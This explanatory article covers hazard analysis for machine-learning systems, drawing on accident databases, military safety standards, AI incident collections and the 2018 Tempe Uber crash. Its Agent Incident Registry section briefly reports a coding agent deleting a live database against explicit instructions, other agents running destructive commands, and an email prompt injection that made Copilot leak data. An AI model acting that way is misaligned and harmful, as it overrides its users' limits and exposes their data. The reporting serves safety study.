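# Starting a hazard analysis from past accidents and known machine-learning errors

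## What is a hazard analysis, and why start it from existing lists?

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how a system could harm someone, done before the system goes into use. Engineers have long done these studies for aircraft electronics, medical devices and nuclear power plants. They now also do them for products that contain machine-learned models, which are programs that derive their behaviour from example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The result is usually a table or diagram that links each possible harm to the conditions that could cause it. Designers use it to decide where to put safeguards.

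An analyst can usually start from past accidents in similar systems and from researchers' catalogues of the mistakes that certain kinds of model make. This is better than starting with an empty page and a few colleagues. Christian Kästner, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends both sources in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*. Understanding the recommendation requires knowing a few terms and the difference between reasoning backward from a harm and forward from a fault.

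### Accident, hazard, root cause, failure mode

A hazard is a state of the whole system in which an accident can happen if outside conditions are unfavourable. An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm to people, property, the environment or society. In an example from Kästner's chapter *Safety*, a delivery robot drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This is a hazard even though the robot has not hit anyone, because somebody could step into its path. Kästner calls a hazard necessary but not sufficient for an accident, since no collision happens if the pavement is empty.

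A root cause is a basic event or condition that contributes to a hazard. For the robot, Kästner lists four candidates: the software misjudges what speed suits the road, the pedestrian-detection model makes a wrong prediction, the speed controller has a bug, or the brakes malfunction. A hazard usually has several root causes, although the word "root" suggests a single one. In this example at least two things have to go wrong together, because three of the candidates explain only the speed and the other explains only the failure to recognise people.

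A failure mode is a way a component can go wrong. The pedestrian detector, for example, can miss a person who is there or report one who is not. When engineers examine the hazard instead of the detector, they call the missed pedestrian a root cause.

Hazards are properties of whole systems, not of individual components. Kästner illustrates this with safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but they also let more pressure build up, so the explosion is worse if the tank does burst. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safer, even if its walls are thinner and less reliable. Similarly, a more accurate pedestrian detector makes the robot's hazard rarer but doesn't help when the detector misses someone, whereas a lower top speed would.

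### Three techniques

Fault tree analysis works backward from an unwanted event. The analyst puts the event at the top of a diagram, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same about each cause until further division stops being useful. The events at the bottom are called basic events. An AND gate joins events that must all occur to cause the event above them, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. In another chapter, *Planning for Mistakes*, Kästner gives the example of a driverless train that traps a passenger in its door. This can happen if the camera-based detection misses the passenger and the pressure sensing in the door also fails, or if an operator switches off the safety systems. The camera-based detection can fail because the model makes a wrong prediction, the camera is defective or the light is bad, and the pressure sensing can fail because the sensor malfunctions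 or the software that reads it crashes.

The analyst uses the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to produce the event at the top. When a passenger is in the doorway, the train has seven. Six pair one of the three camera-side failures with one of the two sensor-side failures, and the seventh is the manual override, which is enough on its own. Adding a second pressure sensor would lengthen every set that contains a sensor malfunction from two events to three. Kästner also suggests keeping the door from closing whenever the sensor software stops responding, which would remove the crash as a cause, along with the three sets that include it.

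Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from failures to their effects. The analyst lists the system's components and the ways each can fail, then works out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. Analysts usually record the results in a table with one row per failure mode and columns for the component, failure mode, effects, possible causes, means of detection and recommended action, often with a number for severity. In the train, a detector that misses a person in the door can lead to an injury, while one that reports a person who is not there keeps the train in the station. Failure modes are more useful when they are specific. For a feature that suggests replies to emails, "wrong prediction" is too broad to help much, so Kästner divides it into replies that are off topic, incomprehensible, misspelled, impolite, offensive, gender biased or late. Each has different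 consequences and calls for a different remedy.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, helps analysts think of failure modes. They combine each component or output with a fixed set of guidewords, such as NO, MORE, LESS, PART OF, REVERSE, EARLY and LATE. For the train's obstacle detector, NO gives an obstacle that goes undetected, PART OF gives one that is only partly detected, and LATE gives one that is detected too late to brake. Some combinations make no sense, such as REVERSE with detecting an obstacle, and others need some imagination. Researchers have proposed extra guidewords for machine learning, including INCOMPLETE and PERTURBED, and analysts can apply the guidewords to training data and monitoring as well as to the model. Kästner counts HAZOP as a forward technique because the failure modes it identifies are then used in an FMEA.

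No technique of this kind can guarantee that the analyst has found every hazard and every cause. Kästner presents all three as ways to organize the knowledge and imagination of the people doing the analysis. The results therefore depend a good deal on who those people are and what they have read beforehand.

### Two lists, two directions

Kästner proposes starting backward analysis from accidents and hazards in accident reports on similar systems, and forward analysis from plausible root causes in existing classifications of machine-learned models' errors. Industry safety standards also list common hazards, although most of these standards predate the wide use of machine learning.

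Accident reports suit fault trees, and error classifications suit FMEA, because of what each source contains. An accident report starts with a harm. The state the system was in just before that harm is a hazard, which goes at the top of a fault tree. An error classification is a published scheme that sorts a model's mistakes into types, without listing harms. "Misses a partly hidden pedestrian" belongs in the failure-mode column of an FMEA, but the analyst still has to work out what such a miss would lead to with this robot, at this speed, on this pavement. Kästner mentions existing collections of common mistakes for object detection, pedestrian detection and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

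A forward search that starts from a published list of known errors can still find new problems, because a familiar detection error may have an unfamiliar consequence in a machine that nobody has built before. This is compatible with Kästner's view that forward search is better than backward search for finding problems that nobody anticipated. Starting from a list is more limiting in backward search, where the list consists of the outcomes themselves, so a hazard that has not yet caused an accident never appears.

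The two directions can also be combined. An analyst may use FMEA to find that a missed pedestrian leads to a certain hazard, then draw a fault tree to find what else could cause that hazard. Kästner gives all this as advice in a few sentences, without a detailed procedure for turning a report or a classification into entries.

### The accident list is an old idea

Engineers were learning from other people's accidents long before vehicles used learned models. Ericson (1969), in *System Safety Analytical Technology Preliminary Hazard Analysis*, set out the practice for Boeing. A preliminary hazard analysis is the first and broadest analysis in a safety programme, and Ericson wanted engineers to begin it while the product was still a concept, when changes are cheap. Part of its purpose was to learn from related programmes "what pitfalls have already been experienced in similar designs" and what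 controls they had needed.

Ericson named four ways of recognising a hazardous element: checklists, experience, engineering judgment and intuition. The manual prints four checklists, which cover general sources of danger, such as corrosion and vibration; stores of energy, such as fuels and spring-loaded devices; hazardous operations during manufacture and testing; and hazardous stages of a space mission. According to the manual, no single checklist is ever really adequate, so engineers should use several and accept the repetition. New kinds of hardware will also bring hazards that the old lists lack. Engineers should therefore use a checklist to prompt ideas about dangers that nobody has yet noticed, as well as to tick off the known ones. The main difficulty with experience from related programmes was obtaining it, since the centres that kept safety data were "still maturing".

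The US military wrote this practice into its contracts. Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, dates the first edition of the US Department of Defense's system safety standard to July 1969, a few months before Ericson's manual. In the second edition, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), one objective of a safety programme is to consider historical safety data from other systems and use them where appropriate. *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) includes a separate task, number 201, for a preliminary hazard list, the first, unranked list of possible hazards that later analyses refine. Contractors had to review safety experience on similar systems for this list and cite the source of each hazard they found that way.

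The task disappeared in 2000, when the department rewrote the standard to state the results it wanted and removed the task descriptions. Government and industry both asked for them back, and they returned in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Under its version of Task 201, the contractor examines the system early in development and reviews nine kinds of historical document on "similar and legacy systems", including mishap (accident) and incident reports, hazard tracking systems, lessons learned, test records and disposal plans. Each entry in the resulting list needs at least a brief description of the hazard and its causal factors. Unfortunately, the minimum no longer includes a reference to the source, which the 1993 edition required. Without it, a later reader cannot tell whether an entry comes from a real accident, an older list or somebody's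 guess.

A contractor must produce the separate preliminary hazard list described in Task 201 only if the contract names that task. If the contract cites the standard but names no task, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. Those general requirements still oblige whoever identifies hazards to consider and use mishap data and lessons from legacy and similar systems.

MIL-STD-882E is still the current edition, published as the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) with a first set of changes dated 27 September 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that the department was considering whether to revise it as 882F or adopt a standard from outside government. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety supplement of 1 May 2026.

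The requirement has lasted because experienced safety engineers think past accidents are worth consulting, but its survival doesn't show how many hazards they find that way. The access problem Ericson complains about has lasted too. The 1993 edition calls for mishap logs "if accessible", and the 2012 edition, in its task on preliminary hazard analysis, calls for mishap data "as accessible". The records are also limited by the military definition of a mishap, which covers death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. Kästner's definition of harm also includes stress, financial loss and political polarisation, and records kept to the military definition will contain little about those.

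### Why the list of model errors is newer

Engineers also use forward analysis on software. Since at least 1993, the Department of Defense has told analysts to consider four ways in which a safety-critical command can go wrong: the software issues it inadvertently, fails to issue it, issues it at the wrong time or gives it the wrong magnitude. An engineer can work out these failure modes from a specification without having seen software fail. If the specification defines when the brakes should engage and how hard, the failure modes are the possible departures from it. HAZOP guidewords also depend on a defined intention, since NO and MORE mean no or more of what the designer intended.

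A machine-learned model has no such specification. The developers of a pedestrian detector supply images with pedestrians marked in them, and training produces a function that more or less reproduces the marks. Nobody has written down the right answer for every possible image, or why it is right. Kästner observes that for some tasks it is not even clear what a correct answer would be. The analyst can still deduce that a detector may miss people or report people who are not there, but not which people or in what circumstances.

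Researchers have formalised one desirable property, robustness. A model *f* is robust if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*) for all inputs *x* and *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, where *d* measures how different two inputs are and ε is the size below which a difference should not matter. For example, the model should give the same answer for two images of a stop sign that differ only by slight blur. This is far from a full specification. A model that calls both images a speed limit sign also satisfies the formula, and someone still has to choose *d*, which determines which disturbances count. No useful model satisfies the formula everywhere, because some inputs always lie close to the boundary between two answers.

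So engineers have to learn how models fail by observing them. Image classifiers have mistaken dogs for wolves because there was snow in the picture, and have failed to recognise cows on a beach because they had learned the usual background along with the animal. Kästner imagines an obstacle detector for trains that is right 99.99 per cent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. The percentage doesn't reveal this pattern, and it would be misleading to treat it as a chance of failure, as one might for a steel axle. Axles break largely independently of one another, whereas two copies of a model make the same mistake on the same image. Adding a second copy of the detector to the fault tree therefore doesn't make the hazard any less likely.

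Kästner advises analysts to treat a wrong prediction as a basic event and not to break it down further, since they can rarely establish why the model made it. An error classification is still useful because it can sort mistakes by their form, such as a person missed, a person seen twice or a box drawn around half a person, without explaining them. An FMEA needs the form of a mistake to trace its effect. But such a classification includes only types of error that have already appeared in someone's data. If a detector is trained and tested only on images of adults, it may fail to detect children on the track, and the tests will not reveal that failure for anyone to classify.

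## What do accident and incident databases record, and what do they leave out?

An analyst who wants to work backward from past harms can start with several public databases, which differ in how they collect records and how much the writers knew about the cause. Professional investigators write some records after a full inquiry. Companies file others within days of a crash because a regulator requires it, and volunteers compile others from newspaper articles. Almost any of these records can supply a hazard for the top of a fault tree, but few explain the causes in enough detail to fill in the branches.

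### Investigations and confidential reports

The most detailed records come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates transport accidents. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the NTSB's aviation database, which users can search by timeline, location, weather, severity, aircraft, operator and phase of flight. Each record has a written narrative, and the investigators' report is added when they finish. Weather and phase of flight help a hazard analyst see which outside conditions turned a hazard into an accident.

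Aviation firmly distinguishes accidents, which involve loss of life or substantial damage, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them first. US operators must always report accidents, but reporting incidents is generally voluntary, according to McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*.

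A full investigation can reveal many causes of one harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites Macrae's work on the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published a great deal about how the company built and ran the vehicle, but most failures of AI systems have no such report.

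Investigators concentrate on serious events. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff can report lesser ones in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). They can describe a near miss or their own mistake, but each report is one participant's account, not an investigator's finding. NASA merges several reports of the same event into one record. It also warns that the reports cannot show how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out.

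### Compulsory crash reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving within defined conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. A crash can qualify for reporting only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

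Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles with an automated driving system, they must also report any crash in which a vehicle is towed within five days, and lesser crashes that damage property monthly. Since June 2025, they have had to report a lesser crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle.

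NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice, puts the number of reporting companies at 106. The regulator plans to make the order a permanent regulation, and it expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,400 on automated driving systems. By comparison, Espeland (2026), who works at NHTSA, counted 1,493 separate crashes over the four years to June 2025 in which a system that needs no human driver was engaged.

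The public files give the company, the vehicle's make, model and year, the month of the crash, the type of road, the object struck and a narrative. A hazard analyst will probably want the narrative most, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, but these are the three public fields that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Tesla did so for four crashes of its Cybercab in September 2026, one of them at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*, which summarises reporting by the news site Electrek. The public can see that those crashes happened, but not what the driver assistance system was doing at the time.

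Even a complete report explains little about a crash, because the order is meant to give early warning. Companies must report an alleged crash before verifying it, and they must pass on new information they receive but need not seek it out. NHTSA cautions that some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A company with better data recording may therefore report more crashes than another company, even if its cars are at least as safe.

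The order also leaves out hazards that have not yet led to a collision. In its May notice, NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless vehicles in July 2026 about vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. An analyst who read only the crash files could miss this pattern, since a car can delay an ambulance without touching it. California has begun to collect some of the missing events. Its motor vehicle department now requires reports of immobilised vehicles and of system failures that affect driving, and monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026 (California DMV, 2026).

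The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) compulsory scheme for medical devices goes further in this respect. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The public reports combine a narrative with codes for the type of device problem, so an analyst can search by failure mode as well as by harm. As with cars, the manufacturer usually writes the account.

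### Collections built from news

No regulator collects accidents across all uses of AI. Outside transport and medicine, analysts rely mostly on three collections of published reports.

McGregor launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, with aviation as the model. Volunteers submit articles, and editors review them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the database in mid-2026, up from the 962 that Richards and colleagues had downloaded in March 2025. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit articles they happen to read. The collection therefore reflects what journalists cover and what a fairly small group of people reads.

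Editors reliably fill in a title, a description, an approximate date, the system, the organisation that used it and the people it harmed or nearly harmed. The database also has optional fields for the type of harm, the failure mode and the technical cause, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most records lack them. Journalists rarely know why a model failed. In 2023 the editors began tagging public responses from the organisations responsible, partly to learn more about causes, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8 per cent of the incidents added since then. They conclude that the database does not fulfil its original purpose of teaching developers about technical failures, though they find it valuable for studying how companies and the public react.

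The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger monitor, which held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026. It uses "hazard" to mean an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, not a state of a system. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. Because the software groups articles within a four-day window, a later article about the same event can become a separate record. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching records, and three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

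The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), which human editors also compile from public sources. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combined AIAAIC with the AI Incident Database to study 499 incidents. The study left out the OECD monitor because it is compiled by software and defines incidents more broadly. An analyst looking for hazards could reasonably use all three, since reading a duplicate takes little time, but duplicates are a bigger problem when counting incidents.

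### Incident, issue and variant

The AI Incident Database's editors have had to decide how to handle reports of dangerous systems that had not visibly harmed anyone, and of systems that repeatedly cause the same harm. McGregor and colleagues proposed three categories. An incident is an alleged event of harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. An issue is an alleged harm by an AI system that has yet to occur or be detected. A variant is an incident that has the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident.

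For example, the editors had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints, but no report of it misidentifying a specific person. Those reports stayed in the review queue while incidents were the only category. The editors could now file them as an issue. The first known misidentification would be an incident, and later ones by the same system would be variants of it. Editors still have to use judgment to separate issues from incidents, because one could argue that the surveillance already harms people's privacy and is therefore an incident.

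Issues are especially valuable to a hazard analyst because they describe dangers that have not yet produced a known accident. Variants mean that the number of records can't be taken as the number of events, since one record may stand for a single event or for thousands. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for self-harm, they found 12 matching incidents for 2025, which together contained an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two records, one about OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms.

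### How an event fails to become a record

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event has to pass six filters to enter a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as a failure of AI, and someone has to make a record that survives. That record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if half of the events reaching each filter passed it, fewer than 2 in 100 would get through all six.

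Databases also miss some kinds of incident more than others. A fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle is likely to be recorded because it is dramatic, plainly involves the technology and attracts official attention. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern. Li and colleagues add that collections of single events tend to miss harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. Finding no records is therefore weak evidence that a slow or scattered harm does not exist, though it would be stronger evidence that there had been no fatal robotaxi crashes.

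New laws will not close this gap soon. The EU's AI Act requires companies responsible for high-risk systems and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but no authority has to publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and neither requires public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026.

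### The Agent Incident Registry

AI agents are systems that act through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. When an agent causes harm, an analyst needs to know what it could do, what prompted it to act and whether a person approved the action. General databases do not consistently record these details. Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda built the Agent Incident Registry to record them and released it in September 2026.

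They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and existing incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged them into 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation from it, and set aside 52 leads that lacked this support.

Kumar and colleagues separate realised harm, in which a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm is possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have lost any, so this counts as a demonstration.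 Across the registry, 184 records (38 per cent) involve realised harm, though the share varies greatly with how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

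The 38 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects the mix of sources. If security researchers had disclosed another 200 unexploited vulnerabilities, the share would have fallen to about 27 per cent without any agent becoming safer.

Individual publishers also affect the results. In 336 records, a generative system, such as a language model, itself took the action, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involve realised harm. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336, none with realised harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31 per cent. Without the ten largest sources, which supplied about half the records, the share is 40 per cent. These changes show how much the share depends on who publishes, but Kumar and colleagues do not offer the higher figure as a correction.

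The same problem makes it hard to tell from these records whether more autonomous systems are more likely to cause harm. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of the records on assistants, 24 per cent of those on semi-autonomous agents and 54 per cent of those on fully autonomous agents. But nearly all the records on assistants are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, while more than half of those on fully autonomous agents are attacks or failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy level in the whole registry the same mix of disclosure types, the shares ranged only from 34 to 45 per cent, with no steady rise. Some of the groups used in that adjustment contain only one or two records, so it does not prove that autonomy makes no difference.

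The registry is more useful for finding what a set of tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a 2024 test suite that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to give 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker has hidden instructions in material that a tool returns to the agent. The registry divides agents' points of exposure into 12 "surfaces", such as browser agents, coding agents and memory stores. Kumar and colleagues mapped the InjecAgent cases to only three of these: 434 to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. The registry also has 92 records of failures that involved no attacker, such as an agent running a destructive command or publishing something nobody asked it to publish. InjecAgent has no cases that test for this kind of failure.

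The gap is real but smaller than the figure of 92 suggests. The registry includes 44 records of physical machines that do not use generative AI, and its subtotals imply that all 44 are among the 92. A test suite for language-model agents would not be expected to cover those machines. Excluding them leaves 48 records, of which 44 involve realised harm. InjecAgent tests only hidden instructions, by design, so the comparison does not show that it does its own job badly. But a developer who relied on this suite alone would have no evidence about agents that fail unprovoked.

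Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them a commercial reason to find gaps in existing tests. They are also using the registry to develop their own test scenarios. One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking them, so we don't know how often two people working independently would agree. Other researchers can check the counts using the data and the mapping of the test suite in the files that accompany the paper.

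An analyst can take triggers and consequences from the registry, but can rarely learn which safeguard failed. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how any safeguard performed, and no record includes information on agents' tool permissions.

### Counts without a denominator

A count of incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often its use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to end up in a record. Mengesha and colleagues separate these three factors, and one can write their relationship as

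*N* = *E* × *h* × *p*

where *N* is the number of recorded harms, *E* is the amount of use, *h* is the average number of harms per unit of use and *p* is the share of harms that get recorded. A database supplies only *N*. To estimate *h*, the analyst also needs *E*, the denominator, and some idea of *p*.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The company had also put more cars on the road, so the threefold rise alone doesn't show whether a mile in a Waymo became more or less dangerous. NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage. In May 2026 it declined to add that requirement, saying that it did not design its crash-reporting order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

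Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but calculating a crash rate that can be compared with human drivers' still takes a lot of work. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, started with reports to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes. Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, whereas companies must report even minor ones, so the researchers kept only the 22 per cent that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes while driverless, over about 50 million miles. That is roughly 1.3 per million miles, 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers in the same places.

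Waymo's rate varied widely between cities. It was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent below in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4 per cent above in Austin. Another 50 of the police-reportable crashes involved Cruise, a rival operator, but the researchers could not calculate its rate because it had not published its mileage. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, so later estimates for its cars can be more precise, but the lack of published mileage remains a problem for other companies.

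An estimate of total use can show that the rate of harm fell while the number of recorded incidents rose. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots and self-harm and found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. They estimated, mainly from OpenAI's published figures, that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in roughly 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so total harm rose while the share of conversations that went badly fell from about 60 to 33 per cent. These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that the number of conversations rose while the rate fell at only 59 per cent.

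One well-documented record is enough to put a hazard on a preliminary list, but estimating how likely the hazard is also requires knowing how much use produced the records. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which also summarises Electrek, describes five collisions that happened after a remote operator took over a Tesla. One car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Anyone designing a robotaxi service with remote operators should therefore list the hazard that an operator drives a car into something nearby. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so these records can't be used to estimate how likely a takeover is to end in a collision.

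## How does an accident report become entries in a hazard list?

An analyst has to adapt an accident report before adding it to a hazard list, because the report describes what one machine did on one day and the list has to cover what a different machine might do. Kästner and the US military both recommend using such reports but give little guidance on how to adapt them.

Chemical engineers have written down more of the method. In *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, Wood and Allford (2025) explain how to draw lessons from one accident report or a group of them, and they expect their advice to work for other technologies. The handbook covers most of the first three steps below. The other three follow from how engineers use a hazard list.

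1. Choose accidents in systems that resemble the new one in a way that matters.
2. Separate each report into the loss, the hazardous state before it, the causes of that state and the defences that failed.
3. Reword each finding so that it could apply to another system.
4. Ask whether it could occur in the new design.
5. Record where the entry came from and how certain it is.
6. Put the hazard at the top of a fault tree and look for further causes beneath it.

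### Choosing similar systems

Two systems can be similar in what they do, where they operate, who or what controls them, and how much energy they could release. Searching by each kind of similarity turns up different accidents. For Kästner's pavement delivery robot, a search by function finds accidents with other delivery machines, including drones. A search by surroundings finds accidents with mobility scooters and bicycles, and a search by control finds accidents with any machine that software steers while a person watches. Energy mostly affects how bad the harm could be. A 50 kg robot at walking pace has about one five-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 39 mph, so the robot may only knock over a person whom the car would kill.

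Systems that otherwise have little in common can be similar in how they are controlled. To explain why a test driver had stopped watching the road, US investigators drew on research into air traffic control and aviation crashes, and on the grounding of a passenger ship whose crew had also relied too much on automation.

Wood and Allford warn against choosing a group of accidents that is too broad or too narrow. Pipeline accidents, for example, make a poor group unless the pipes carry the same substance, because pressure, temperature and diameter vary so much. A study limited to dioxin releases like the one at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 would have very few cases, while Wood and Allford typically include 25 to 100 in a study.

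In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) propose labelling each record in the AI Incident Database with the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition. This makes the records easier to search by function, but an analyst interested in surroundings, control or energy still has to read them.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in this crash. The main record is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, and there was no crosswalk where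 the woman crossed.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
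| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

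The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from a pedestrian's movement that they would cross, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second after recognising an emergency, because a false alarm could cause a violent manoeuvre. During that second, the software was supposed to confirm the danger or the human operator was supposed to take over, but no alert told the operator to do so. When the second ended, the car could not avoid the woman within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften a collision. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to plan a gentle slowdown, but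 the car hit her at about 39 mph.

The operator's job was to watch the road and intervene. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

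Other protections were already missing that evening. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months earlier. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and no manager worked solely on safety. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

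### Separating the findings

The loss was the woman's death. The hazardous state was a car moving at about 44 mph when neither its software nor its operator was ready to respond to someone crossing. That state did not depend on her being there. On the previous lap of the route, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road without a crash.

Wood and Allford suggest separating causes from defences by writing a timeline and then turning it into a bow tie. A bow tie is a diagram with the moment of lost control in the middle, what should have prevented it on the left and what should have limited the harm on the right. In a chemical plant, the middle is usually the escape of a substance. For Tempe, it could be the moment when the car was on course to hit a person whose crossing it had not predicted. The changing classifications, the discarded positions and the missing goal go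 on the left. Uber's emergency braking, Volvo's emergency braking and the operator go on the right. The analyst then asks why each one failed, which leads to the missing second operator and the unwatched recordings.

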